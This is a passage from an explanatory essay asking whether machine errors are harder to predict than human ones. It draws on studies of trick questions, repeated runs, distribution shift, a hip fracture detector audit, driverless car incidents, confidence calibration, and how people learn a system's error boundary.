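These findings are dated because the study left out models that reason at length before answering or that use tools such as calculators, and most current models do both. Tests of later models suggest that they still tend to do worse on problems people find harder, but that human difficulty is often a poor guide to what a strong model can do. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three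 judgments were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three were wrong, so a user who ignored its answers to those puzzles because people had failed them would have discarded mostly correct answers.

The topic of a question sometimes predicts a model's errors better than the question's difficulty does. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60% of beginner questions in French and 48% of expert questions. Five French speakers then answered the questions on the six topics where the models had done worst. The people did steadily worse from beginner to expert level, whereas the models stayed near random guessing at every level, probably because their training data contained little about those topics. Five people is a very small sample, and the models were bound to look bad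 on topics chosen because they had done worst on them. But the pattern suggests that users could test a model on a topic's beginner questions. If it does badly, it probably has no information about the topic, and if it does well, there is more reason to try it on harder questions.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other on a question and how well a model agreed with them. The estimate is very uncertain, so a modest link may exist. The paper's explanation is again that people and models find different things hard. Human markers disagree when a marking scheme is vague, while models struggle with children's spelling.

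### Trick questions and puzzles

The most striking recent failures come from questions designed to produce them. In one, a person who wants to wash her car lives 50 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions of this type. In some, a person asks for help with an impossible plan, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, and gives figures that invite a calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the twelve did so less than 30% of the time.

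These rates are a poor measure of how often models fail in ordinary use, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept only questions that a strong model had failed, and rewrote those it passed to hide the trap better. People would look just as foolish on questions chosen in the same way from those that people get wrong. More usefully, the researchers found that the failures follow a pattern. Each additional number in the question made models more likely to fall for the trap. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading framing, the models usually answered correctly. Simple instructions in the prompt also prevented many of the errors. So a user who knows about the pattern can often tell which questions are risky, even though they seem easy to her.

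Some failures also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a person playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special set-up.

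Models still perform unevenly on physical tasks. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested current models on controlling a simulated robot arm. GPT-6 Astra was good at placing objects and operating a stove, and Gemini 4 Argon put objects in a basket without failure in several tests. All the models had trouble with precise arrangements and with tasks that took several steps, and Claude Opus 5 got worse when it reasoned for longer. Most people would find all of these tasks trivial, so their own sense of difficulty would not help them predict which ones a model could do.

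### Repeated runs

Language models often give different answers to the same question, partly because they choose their words with some randomness. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off in the models that allowed it, and the agents' results still varied. Tiny rounding differences and the number of other requests on a server can change an answer. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others, even with models released in mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.

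Many of the agents also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, a change most people would consider irrelevant, but they coped well with simulated server failures. The newest models were somewhat less sensitive to wording. Some of the apparent unpredictability came from flaws in the test itself. Another group had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark. On the other 26 tasks, nearly all the agents predicted their own success better, but they were not reliably more consistent.

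Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which recurs, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right sales forecast is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. If a model answers 104 or 116 equally often, its average answer is 110, so bias contributes 100 and variance 36. Variance is then 26% of the total, a share Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. They estimated it by asking each question at least thirty times, using a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

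This share grew as models reasoned for longer. That is partly because hard questions take more reasoning, but even on the same question, runs with longer reasoning than usual were much less consistent, although about as accurate. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions and equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The trend for hard questions is noisy, and the models date from 2025. Larger models also made fewer errors overall, so models can become more accurate while their remaining errors become more erratic.

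Averaging the answers from E runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so an owner can remove most of the variance by asking the same question ten times. But averaging can't help after an agent has already sent a payment.

A single test run can miss the problem. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models each attempted a marking task three times. Several models made no mistakes when they completed the task, but failed to complete it at least once. A conventional test with one run might have ranked them among the best.

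### How well people predict people

None of this shows that people are easier to predict. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) directly compared how well people could predict an AI and a human. In the study, 119 students practised a computer game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of forty recorded landings, twenty by an AI and twenty by a trained human player, and earned money for predicting which would succeed. The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

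The students were about nine percentage points more accurate at predicting the human's landings than the AI's. The difference appeared whether or not they knew who was playing, so it probably came from the way the AI flew. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them, whereas people usually steadied the ship above the landing pad before descending. The students predicted the AI's landings correctly about 59% of the time, but 60% of those landings succeeded, so a student who always predicted success would have done as well.

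The students wrongly thought they had predicted both players equally well. Students who landed more ships themselves were no better at predicting landings, but they thought they were. The study is good evidence that people find it harder to anticipate a machine that works in an unfamiliar way, at least at first. But it used one simple game and gave the students no feedback on their predictions, so it doesn't show what they would have learned with practice.

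People may also be too confident that they understand each other. In 2022, Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner published experiments in which people rated how well they understood a decision process, tried to explain it, and then rated their understanding again. The ratings fell further for human decision-makers than for algorithms, which suggests that people had overrated their understanding of humans more. The researchers' explanation is that we assume other people decide as we would. If so, human errors seem more predictable partly because we rarely test our predictions of them.

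Human experts are less consistent than they appear. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Experts also contradict their own earlier judgments. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, sometimes reach a different conclusion when they see the same pair of prints again.

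### Fair comparisons

The underwriters' figure compares different people, so we should compare it with the disagreement between different models. We should compare repeated runs of one model with the same person judging the same case twice. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* instead compares repeated runs of one model with single answers from many people. In early 2026, he put the car-wash question ten times to each of 53 models and once to each of 10,000 people. GPT-5 was right on seven runs out of ten and 71.5% of the people were right, so he concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so 71.5% of them might give the right answer every time and the rest the wrong one every time. Each person would then be perfectly consistent, which GPT-5 was not.

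The other models in the test were mostly very consistent. Five were right on all ten runs and 33 were wrong on all ten, so only 15 of the 53 varied at all. Across all 530 runs, the answer was right 20% of the time. Someone who picked one of these models at random would have had good reason to prefer a random person's answer to this question, but no reason to call most of the models' errors unpredictable. (Wunderlich's employer sells a service for making models more reliable, and the test included many older and smaller models.)

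A fair comparison should also test people and machines under similar conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) partly explains the low early scores on the puzzle games. The official test did not let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain that reasoning and condense a long history. Most people would also play badly if they forgot their plan after every move. For someone deciding whether to rely on a product, though, the relevant results come from the set-up the product uses.

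Even the definition of jaggedness favours people. Morris and colleagues measure it by scoring a model on each task in standard deviations above or below the human average and calculating how much the scores vary across tasks. A model that is equally far above the human average on every task scores zero, and so does the average person by construction. The researchers point out that people are uneven too. Many can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. We don't find this strange because we are used to it. In an illustration with two tasks, mathematics and visual puzzles, their index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model was much better at the puzzles. Two tasks are too few to show a general trend.

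### Where machine errors are more predictable

Machine errors are easiest to predict when the machine is a simple formula. If a clinic finds that its formula misjudges one patient, it knows the formula will give the same answer for every other patient with the same recorded facts. The clinic can't be as sure about a doctor, who may judge the same facts differently late on a Friday.

The results for image classifiers point the same way if we predict a network's errors from another network's errors instead of a person's. On the images with conflicting textures, a person's errors were of little use for predicting ResNet-50's, but CORnet-S's errors predicted them well, and much better than one person's errors predicted another's. Engineers who test such systems can therefore often predict where a new network will fail from where an older one failed, even if they could never have guessed it from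 their own experience.

Machines are also much easier to test than people, partly because a model need not remember earlier attempts at the same question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a program, built from extensive testing, that predicts whether a given model will succeed on a particular new item. The program uses ratings of what each task demands on 18 scales, made with rubrics that people can understand and apply. It predicted well even for kinds of task that were not in its data. Errors that look random to a user can therefore be fairly regular when someone has measured the right features of the task. But a prediction helps the user only if someone has made it for the model she is using and shows it to her before she acts on the answer.

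## Do machines fail without warning on unusual cases and under changed conditions?

A program that predicts a machine's errors from past tests works only while new cases resemble the old ones, and the machine's own test score has the same limitation. Developers usually split one collection of cases at random, train the machine on one part and test it on the rest, so both parts contain the same kinds of cases in about the same proportions. The questions a business owner asks next year may be quite different.

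### How a good test score can mislead

*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes several types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y | x), stays the same. This happens if farmers start using a tax program that learned from shopkeepers' questions. The law has not changed, but the program has seen few examples of the rules that farmers need. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. If a new law alters the mileage rate, for example, last year's right answer to the same question is now wrong.

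The outcome can also become rarer or more common. Suppose a detector flags 95.5% of broken hips and 0.5% of healthy ones. If half the patients have a broken hip, more than 99% of its alarms are correct. If one patient in a hundred does, only about 66% are correct, even though the detector has not changed.

Groh complains that these definitions describe the symptoms of a change and not its cause, such as a new kind of camera or a new group of customers. Users can often spot the cause without statistics, but some causes are very subtle. When researchers rebuilt two standard image tests by closely following the original procedures, the accuracy of existing models fell by 3% to 15%, although there was no obvious difference between the old and new photos. The models that had done best on the old tests mostly still did best on the new ones, so the old scores were more useful for choosing a model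 than for predicting how often it would be right.

A test score can also mislead when conditions stay the same, because an average can hide a small group of cases on which the machine does badly. Groh cites an audit of commercial programs that classified people's gender from photos. Their error rate was under 1% for men with light skin but as high as 35% for women with dark skin. Common face datasets consisted mostly of people with light skin, so these errors would barely have lowered the average score in a test on them.

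A machine can be more accurate than a person overall but much less accurate on rare cases. In an invented example, a machine gets 98% of ordinary cases and 60% of rare ones right, while a person gets 94% of both right. If 50 in every 1,000 cases are rare, the machine makes 39 errors per 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 96.1%, and the person makes 60. But on the 50 rare cases, the machine makes 20 errors and the person makes three. If the machine is moved to a place where a fifth of cases are rare, its accuracy drops to 90.4%, below the person's 94%. The two are equally accurate when about 10.5% of cases are rare.

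Machines also fail when they rely on a feature that only happened to go with the right answer, as the husky and wolf classifier relied on snow. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected hip fractures from X-rays moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. (AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The network could also tell which scanner had taken the image. When the researchers balanced the test so that fractures were equally common across types of patient, scanners and hospital procedures, the AUC fell to 0.52. The network could have lost most of its usefulness as soon as a hospital replaced its scanners.

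### The hip fracture detector

Very good systems can have these problems too. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network they had trained to find hip fractures using 45,786 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures, the network had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

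At its chosen threshold, the network found 95.5% of the fractures and correctly cleared 99.5% of the healthy hips, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. (The paper's text mistakenly calls the false alarm a false negative, which doesn't match the percentages.) The best figures from any doctor were 94.5% and 97.5%. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the doctors, because they had no clinical notes and their requests for another scan counted as "no fracture". When the researchers counted those requests as fractures instead, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

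A radiologist then reviewed the network's ten errors. Three were among the six patients whose bones looked abnormal for other reasons, such as Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% overall and 1.8% among everyone else. With only six patients, the true rate could be from about 12% to 88%. If the ten errors had fallen at random, the chance of three or more landing on six patients picked beforehand would be about 1 in 4,600. However, the researchers defined the group only after seeing the errors, and a search for patterns in ten errors is likely to find some. The result is a good reason to test the network on more such patients, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate among them.

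Another of the missed fractures was badly displaced, meaning the broken parts had moved well out of line. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this an "inhuman error". They suggest that the displaced pieces may have formed a smooth curve like one the network seemed to treat as a sign of a healthy hip, but they add that little can be learned from a single case. The network did well on severely displaced fractures overall, with an AUC of 1.000 compared with 0.946 for the radiologists. It did worst on subtle fractures, where most people would expect errors, although there were only nine of them. A hospital that rejected the network because of the displaced fracture might well miss more displaced fractures as a result.

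The results were more worrying when the researchers tried the network, unchanged, on 81 images from another hospital, Stanford in California. It still ranked fractures above healthy hips almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.980, but it found only 30 of the 40 fractures (75%). Scores were lower at Stanford, so many fractures that would have scored above the threshold of 0.62 in Adelaide scored below it. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised the share of fractures found to about 97%, but caused false alarms on five of the 41 healthy hips.

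A doctor at Stanford could not have noticed this from any single X-ray, but a tally of a few hundred local results would have revealed it. Grove and Meehl recommended this check to clinics that borrow a formula. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) make the general case for such checks in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warning that people may miss a medical system's unpredictable errors entirely unless they look for them. For a doctor with one patient, then, the network did fail without warning, but the hospital could have found the fault before using the network on anyone.

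### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer record in real use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported on 127 million miles driven up to September 2025. Its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury, and about 80% fewer involving any injury, than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. This is a fairer comparison than the one between Tesla's highway miles and all American driving.

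The same cars made some mistakes that seem elementary. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least nineteen times that school year when a Waymo car passed a stopped bus. Some of these happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company then issued a recall to correct the software again. Judging from surveys of American bus drivers, people also illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. Unlike human drivers, though, Waymo's cars all run essentially the same software, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them. That makes the error easier to notice and, once someone finds a fix that works, easier to remove.

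On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. The cars did detect that something was unusual and warn the staff, but the system failed because its designers had assumed that warnings would arrive a few at a time.

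For a passenger who wants to avoid injury, none of this outweighs the crash record, which would already include any crash at a school bus or a dark junction. But the record leaves out harm done without a crash, and a car that stalls in front of a fire engine may do a lot of it. American drivers also kill only a little more than one person per hundred million miles, so 127 million miles are too few to estimate the death rate reliably, let alone the risk of a rare event that affects every car at once. A city preparing for an earthquake therefore has more reason to worry about driverless cars than a passenger on an ordinary evening does.

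### Confidence when conditions change

A low confidence score is the most obvious warning a machine could give, but scores that are well calibrated on one mix of cases may be poorly calibrated on another. Suppose a machine gives 90% confidence to two kinds of case that it can't tell apart. In testing, 900 of these cases were ordinary and it got 95% of them right, while 100 were unusual and it got 45% right. It was therefore right on 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 cases, so the score was perfectly calibrated. At a new site where half of these cases are unusual, only 70% of the answers will be right, but the score will still be 90%.

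Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested confidence scores on images that they blurred or corrupted to different degrees. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased for all the common scoring methods they tried. Methods that gave well-calibrated scores on clean images did not always do so on corrupted ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best. A confidence score may therefore still help under changed conditions, but people should not read it as the chance of being right until someone has checked its calibration under those conditions.

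The Stanford result shows that a model can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate well. The fracture network's scores still separated broken hips from healthy ones, so a doctor could have learned a lot by comparing each patient's score with those of other Stanford patients, but taking the scores at face value would have meant sending ten people home with broken hips. Repairing the scores requires some local cases with known answers. Changing the threshold would not help if the scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

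Users may get no warning that a language model's answer is doubtful, even when the model assigned that answer a low probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from three language models, each with a short explanation written by the model, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, the probability it had assigned to its answer. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

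When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by opening with an admission of doubt, people's judgments improved on both counts. The models they used, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding still matters because it shows that part of the problem lies in the wording, which is much easier to change than the model's knowledge. Rewording can't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues found many such answers in their tests of a newer model.

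### Detecting unusual inputs

Developers can also build a separate check that compares each new case with the training data and raises an alert if it looks too different. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together. Suppose a health program uses height and weight, which have a correlation r of 0.8 in its training data. If a patient is a standard deviations from the average height and b from the average weight, the squared distance is

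D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

A patient two standard deviations above average in both height and weight is at a distance of about 2.1, while a patient two above in height and two below in weight is at about 6.3. The second patient's individual measurements are no more extreme than the first's, but the combination is very rare, and checking each measurement separately would miss it.

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) applied detectors of this kind to published models that diagnose conditions such as skin cancer and Parkinson's disease from images, sounds and movement. The models gave unreasonable predictions on data unlike their training data. The researchers turned the detector's output into a score that people could read, which helped participants in a user study decide when to trust a result.

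Simpler checks work when developers know which cases to exclude. The fracture network cannot handle hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hips in the original collection, but the system automatically detects these images and sets them aside. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends that hospitals also watch for changes in the source of a model's data, such as a new type of scanner, and give staff a way to report them. Staff who know that a scanner has been replaced may have better evidence of a coming failure than the software does.

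An input check misses two kinds of error. It can't detect concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before. The owner's question about mileage is ordinary, and only someone who knows about the new law can tell that the answer is out of date. The check also misses errors on familiar inputs from a subgroup on which the machine does badly. And many unusual inputs cause no error, so a sensitive check will often raise false alarms, and people will learn to ignore it.

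Philosophers use the term "defeater" for evidence that should make a person give up a belief, and they distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the source is unreliable in this case, such as an alert that the patient's measurements are unlike anything in the training data. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a second test showing that a hip the system called broken is intact. An undercutting alert gives the user a reason to stop relying on the answer but doesn't provide a better one. Rebutting evidence can expose errors in cases that look entirely normal, including errors due to concept drift, but somebody has to collect it from outside the system.

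Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 shows why rebutting evidence matters. The Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming missiles and reported them with its highest level of certainty, so its confidence gave him no hint of the error. Petrov distrusted the system, but he also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. That rebutting evidence came from his knowledge of war rather than from the machine.

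Such evidence has to reach the person in time. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a military aircraft, killing 290 people. The ship's system had first identified the plane correctly, but an operator then forgot to reset the range of the equipment and picked up a signal from a different aircraft on the ground. The airliner was climbing, which an attacker would not have been doing, but that information was on screens far from the ones that showed its path. The crew also misread a list of civilian flights amid confusion over time zones. The people deciding whether to fire did not see the evidence against the wrong identification or did not put it together.

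### How people respond to unusual cases

People may rely on machines more for unusual cases, when relying on them less would partly make up for the lack of warnings. In a 2021 experiment, *You’d Better Stop!*, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that people relied on a model more for cases that did not resemble its training data than for cases that did, even though the model did worse on the unfamiliar ones. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls this surprising. A natural explanation is that a case unlike the machine's training data may also be unfamiliar to the person, and people who are unsure of themselves tend to take advice. Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, studied how people react to unexpected suggestions from AI. According to IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, their findings suggest that AI influences people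 more in rare circumstances, when it is also more likely to be wrong.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, got more mixed results from a larger study. It had three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. In two tasks, people read a short profile of a defendant and predicted whether he would break the terms of his pretrial release or whether he would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The researchers trained simple models only on defendants of about 25 and over, or only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases similar to the training data and ten that differed from it, which were younger defendants or shorter biographies. Some participants saw the model's predictions, with explanations, and others worked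 alone.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people working alone and for the model. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

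The model's lead shrank on every task when the cases were unfamiliar, but people did not clearly overtake it on any of them. On the first task, the model's accuracy fell by more than thirteen points and people's by five, leaving them about level. This supports relying on the model much less for young defendants than its overall score would suggest, but not preferring an untrained person, who was barely better than chance on the same cases. On biographies, the model was still well ahead. Liu, Lai and Tan chose the groups to maximize the model's loss of accuracy, so a typical change in the mix of cases would probably reduce its accuracy less.

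Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate on the profession task but made no clear difference on the two tasks about defendants. On familiar cases, people who saw the predictions were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, they were about as accurate as the model in the two tasks about defendants and less accurate in the profession task.

Participants agreed with the model less often about young defendants, by about ten percentage points on the first task. This is not good evidence that they were being cautious, because people who never saw the model's predictions also gave answers that matched them less often for these defendants. Much of the difference may have arisen because the model and the participants judged young people differently. On biographies, agreement was slightly higher for the unfamiliar cases. The researchers suggest that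 short texts left people less sure of their own answers, which would fit Chiang and Yin's result.

Whether people do better than a machine on unusual cases therefore depends on whether the cases are unusual for people too. In a test in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), a program learns to read handwritten digits and then has to read numbers from street photos. The program does badly on the photos, and a method that detects unfamiliar images and passes them to people does much better. The researchers simulated the people, assuming that they would read both kinds of digit about equally well. That assumption is safe for digits, and would be for a husky in snow or the professor's broken leg, but it would have been wrong for young defendants, whom the participants in the other study also found harder to judge.

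Rules for combining human and machine judgment can also stop working when the topic changes, although they don't always. Byun and Wilder worked out how much weight to give human and model forecasts on some topics, then applied those weights to a topic they had left out. On questions about closing prices, the weights from other topics did better than weights fitted to closing-price questions, with a squared error of 0.178 against 0.343. The researchers think this may be because they had more data from the other topics. On another group of questions, the weights from other topics did slightly worse (0.170 against 0.137).

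Even people who know how to correct a machine may not know when to do it. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who could adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions in *Warnings and Endorsements*. The ideal adjustment was small for typical cases and larger for outliers, which were unlike the algorithm's training data. Participants who saw a mixture of the two adjusted them by amounts that were too similar. Their final answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only typical cases or only outliers. So people handled outliers reasonably well when they saw nothing else, but had difficulty switching between outliers and typical cases.

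The researchers then added a warning that appeared when a case had values outside the usual range. It reduced the distance between people's predictions and the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, a message that a case was typical, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If the same proportions applied to the first experiment, people who saw mixed cases would still make errors about a quarter to two-fifths larger than people who saw only one kind. The endorsement may matter more than it seems, because people who make large corrections everywhere spoil many good predictions, and a warning alone does not show them which predictions to keep. In a third experiment, the alerts still helped when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data, where it is least clear whether a prediction needs a warning.

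## Can people learn where a machine goes wrong?

An alert can only flag the kinds of cases its designers thought of. For other cases, users have to learn from experience which answers to doubt. Clerks at the parcel company would soon notice that the sorting machine misdirects parcels with handwritten labels, even if nobody told them. Whether people can learn where other machines go wrong depends on what the errors have in common and on whether users find out about the errors.

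### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues distinguish a machine's error boundary, the line between its right and wrong answers, from its decision boundary. A bank's loan program has a decision boundary between the applicants it approves and those it turns down, and an error boundary between the applicants it judges correctly and those it misjudges. A user's mental model is her guess about the error boundary, based on the features she can see in a case.

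The researchers expected three properties to affect how easily people form an accurate mental model. The first is parsimony, or how simply someone can describe the errors. "Wrong about older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than a description that also includes younger patients with low blood pressure. The second is stochasticity, or how imperfectly the description separates errors from successes. A machine might misjudge every patient who fits the description, or only nine in ten. Its errors may look partly random to the user even if they follow an exact rule, because the rule may depend on information the user lacks. The third is the number of features each case has.

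The more features there are, the more combinations a user has to consider to learn where the machine fails. Suppose that each feature has two possible values, such as small or large, and that the machine fails on one combination of two values, such as small circles. There are 12 such combinations with three features and 180 with ten. If the machine fails on either of two combinations, there are up to 66 possible pairs even with three features.

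### The factory game

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with an online game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Participants could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the right one. As in the earlier illustration, accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers decided at random which kinds of objects counted as defective, so participants could learn when to trust Marvin but could not get better at inspecting objects themselves.

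Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the quarter who performed worst. They wanted to exclude people who weren't trying, but they probably also excluded some who tried and learned slowly, so the results describe the better learners.

On average, participants got closer to the best possible earnings as they played. They earned less when Marvin failed on two combinations of features instead of one, and generally less when objects had more features. But they did better when a single combination included an extra condition, for example when Marvin failed only on small red circles instead of on all small circles. The researchers attribute this to the errors being more specific.

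Participants also learned when Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group, as long as it was always right about the rest. They made little progress when it was wrong about 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else. About half of them made the best choice in a typical round, and this hardly improved with practice. The payoffs may be part of the reason. Outside the problem group, accepting an answer now earned an average of only

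0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. Scattered errors thus made the boundary harder to learn and also less worth learning. A participant who gave up and overrode every answer lost little by it.

One participant's choices show how a mental model develops. Objects in her game had three visible features (size, colour and shape), and Marvin was wrong only about small circles. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its answers about small blue circles and lost money on several before she learned to override those too. Then she accepted another wrong answer about a small red circle. After that, she apparently realised that colour made no difference, and she made the best choice every time from then on. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

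Every wrong answer she accepted cost her as much as she earned from four right ones. Her early rule was too narrow, but people can also form rules that are too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects. Outside the game, an overly broad rule may last longer, because someone who never uses a machine for some kinds of cases won't discover that it handles them well.

The game also made learning easier than it usually is, because participants saw the result of each decision at once. A business owner may not hear about a wrong tax answer until the tax office writes to her a year later. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so the conclusions still depend heavily on this one artificial task.

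### When an update moves the errors

A user's knowledge of one version of a machine may mislead her about the next. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this with the same game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new version is still right where the old one was. When an update after 75 rounds broke the pattern participants had learned, their results got worse, which could happen even if the new version was more accurate.

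This example illustrates how, using the game's payoffs and invented error rates. The old version is wrong about all small circles, which make up 20% of objects, and the user has learned to override it for them. The table compares two possible updates, each of which halves the number of errors. Small red circles and large squares each make up 10% of objects.

| Version | Accuracy | Cents per object with her old habits | Cents per object once she has learned the new pattern |
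|---|---|---|---|
| Old, wrong about small circles | 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| New, wrong about small red circles | 90% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| New, wrong about large squares | 90% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The update that introduces errors on large squares costs her 2.0 cents per object until she notices the change, and earns her an extra 0.4 cents per object afterwards. If she notices after 20 objects, she needs another 100 to make up the loss. The update is therefore still worthwhile for a user who expects to keep the new version for a long time, but a user who faces frequent updates may never recover her losses. Microsoft's account of the research, *Creating better AI partners*, says developers can sometimes make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy.

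Language models are updated often, and the updates break some answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small models that anyone can download. In the five main updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, of which the old versions had solved 43 to 125, each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. In another case, the old version of a model correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version answered that it is the howler monkey.

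A user would have trouble guessing which answers an update will break. On multiple-choice questions, the broken answers tended to be ones the old version had given with low confidence, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. Statistical signals from the models did not solve the problem either, since none worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the tenth of questions that looked riskiest back to the old version. In one case this raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but in others the old version's mistakes cancelled out most of the benefit.

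The same thing happens with larger models and less clear-cut tasks. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether responses from three versions each of GPT-4o and a large Llama 3 model met various requirements. After an update, 22.9% of results got worse, while the rest stayed the same or improved. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not mention. For instance, one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. Users can partly protect themselves by stating what they want, but the models met each stated requirement less reliably as the prompt listed more.

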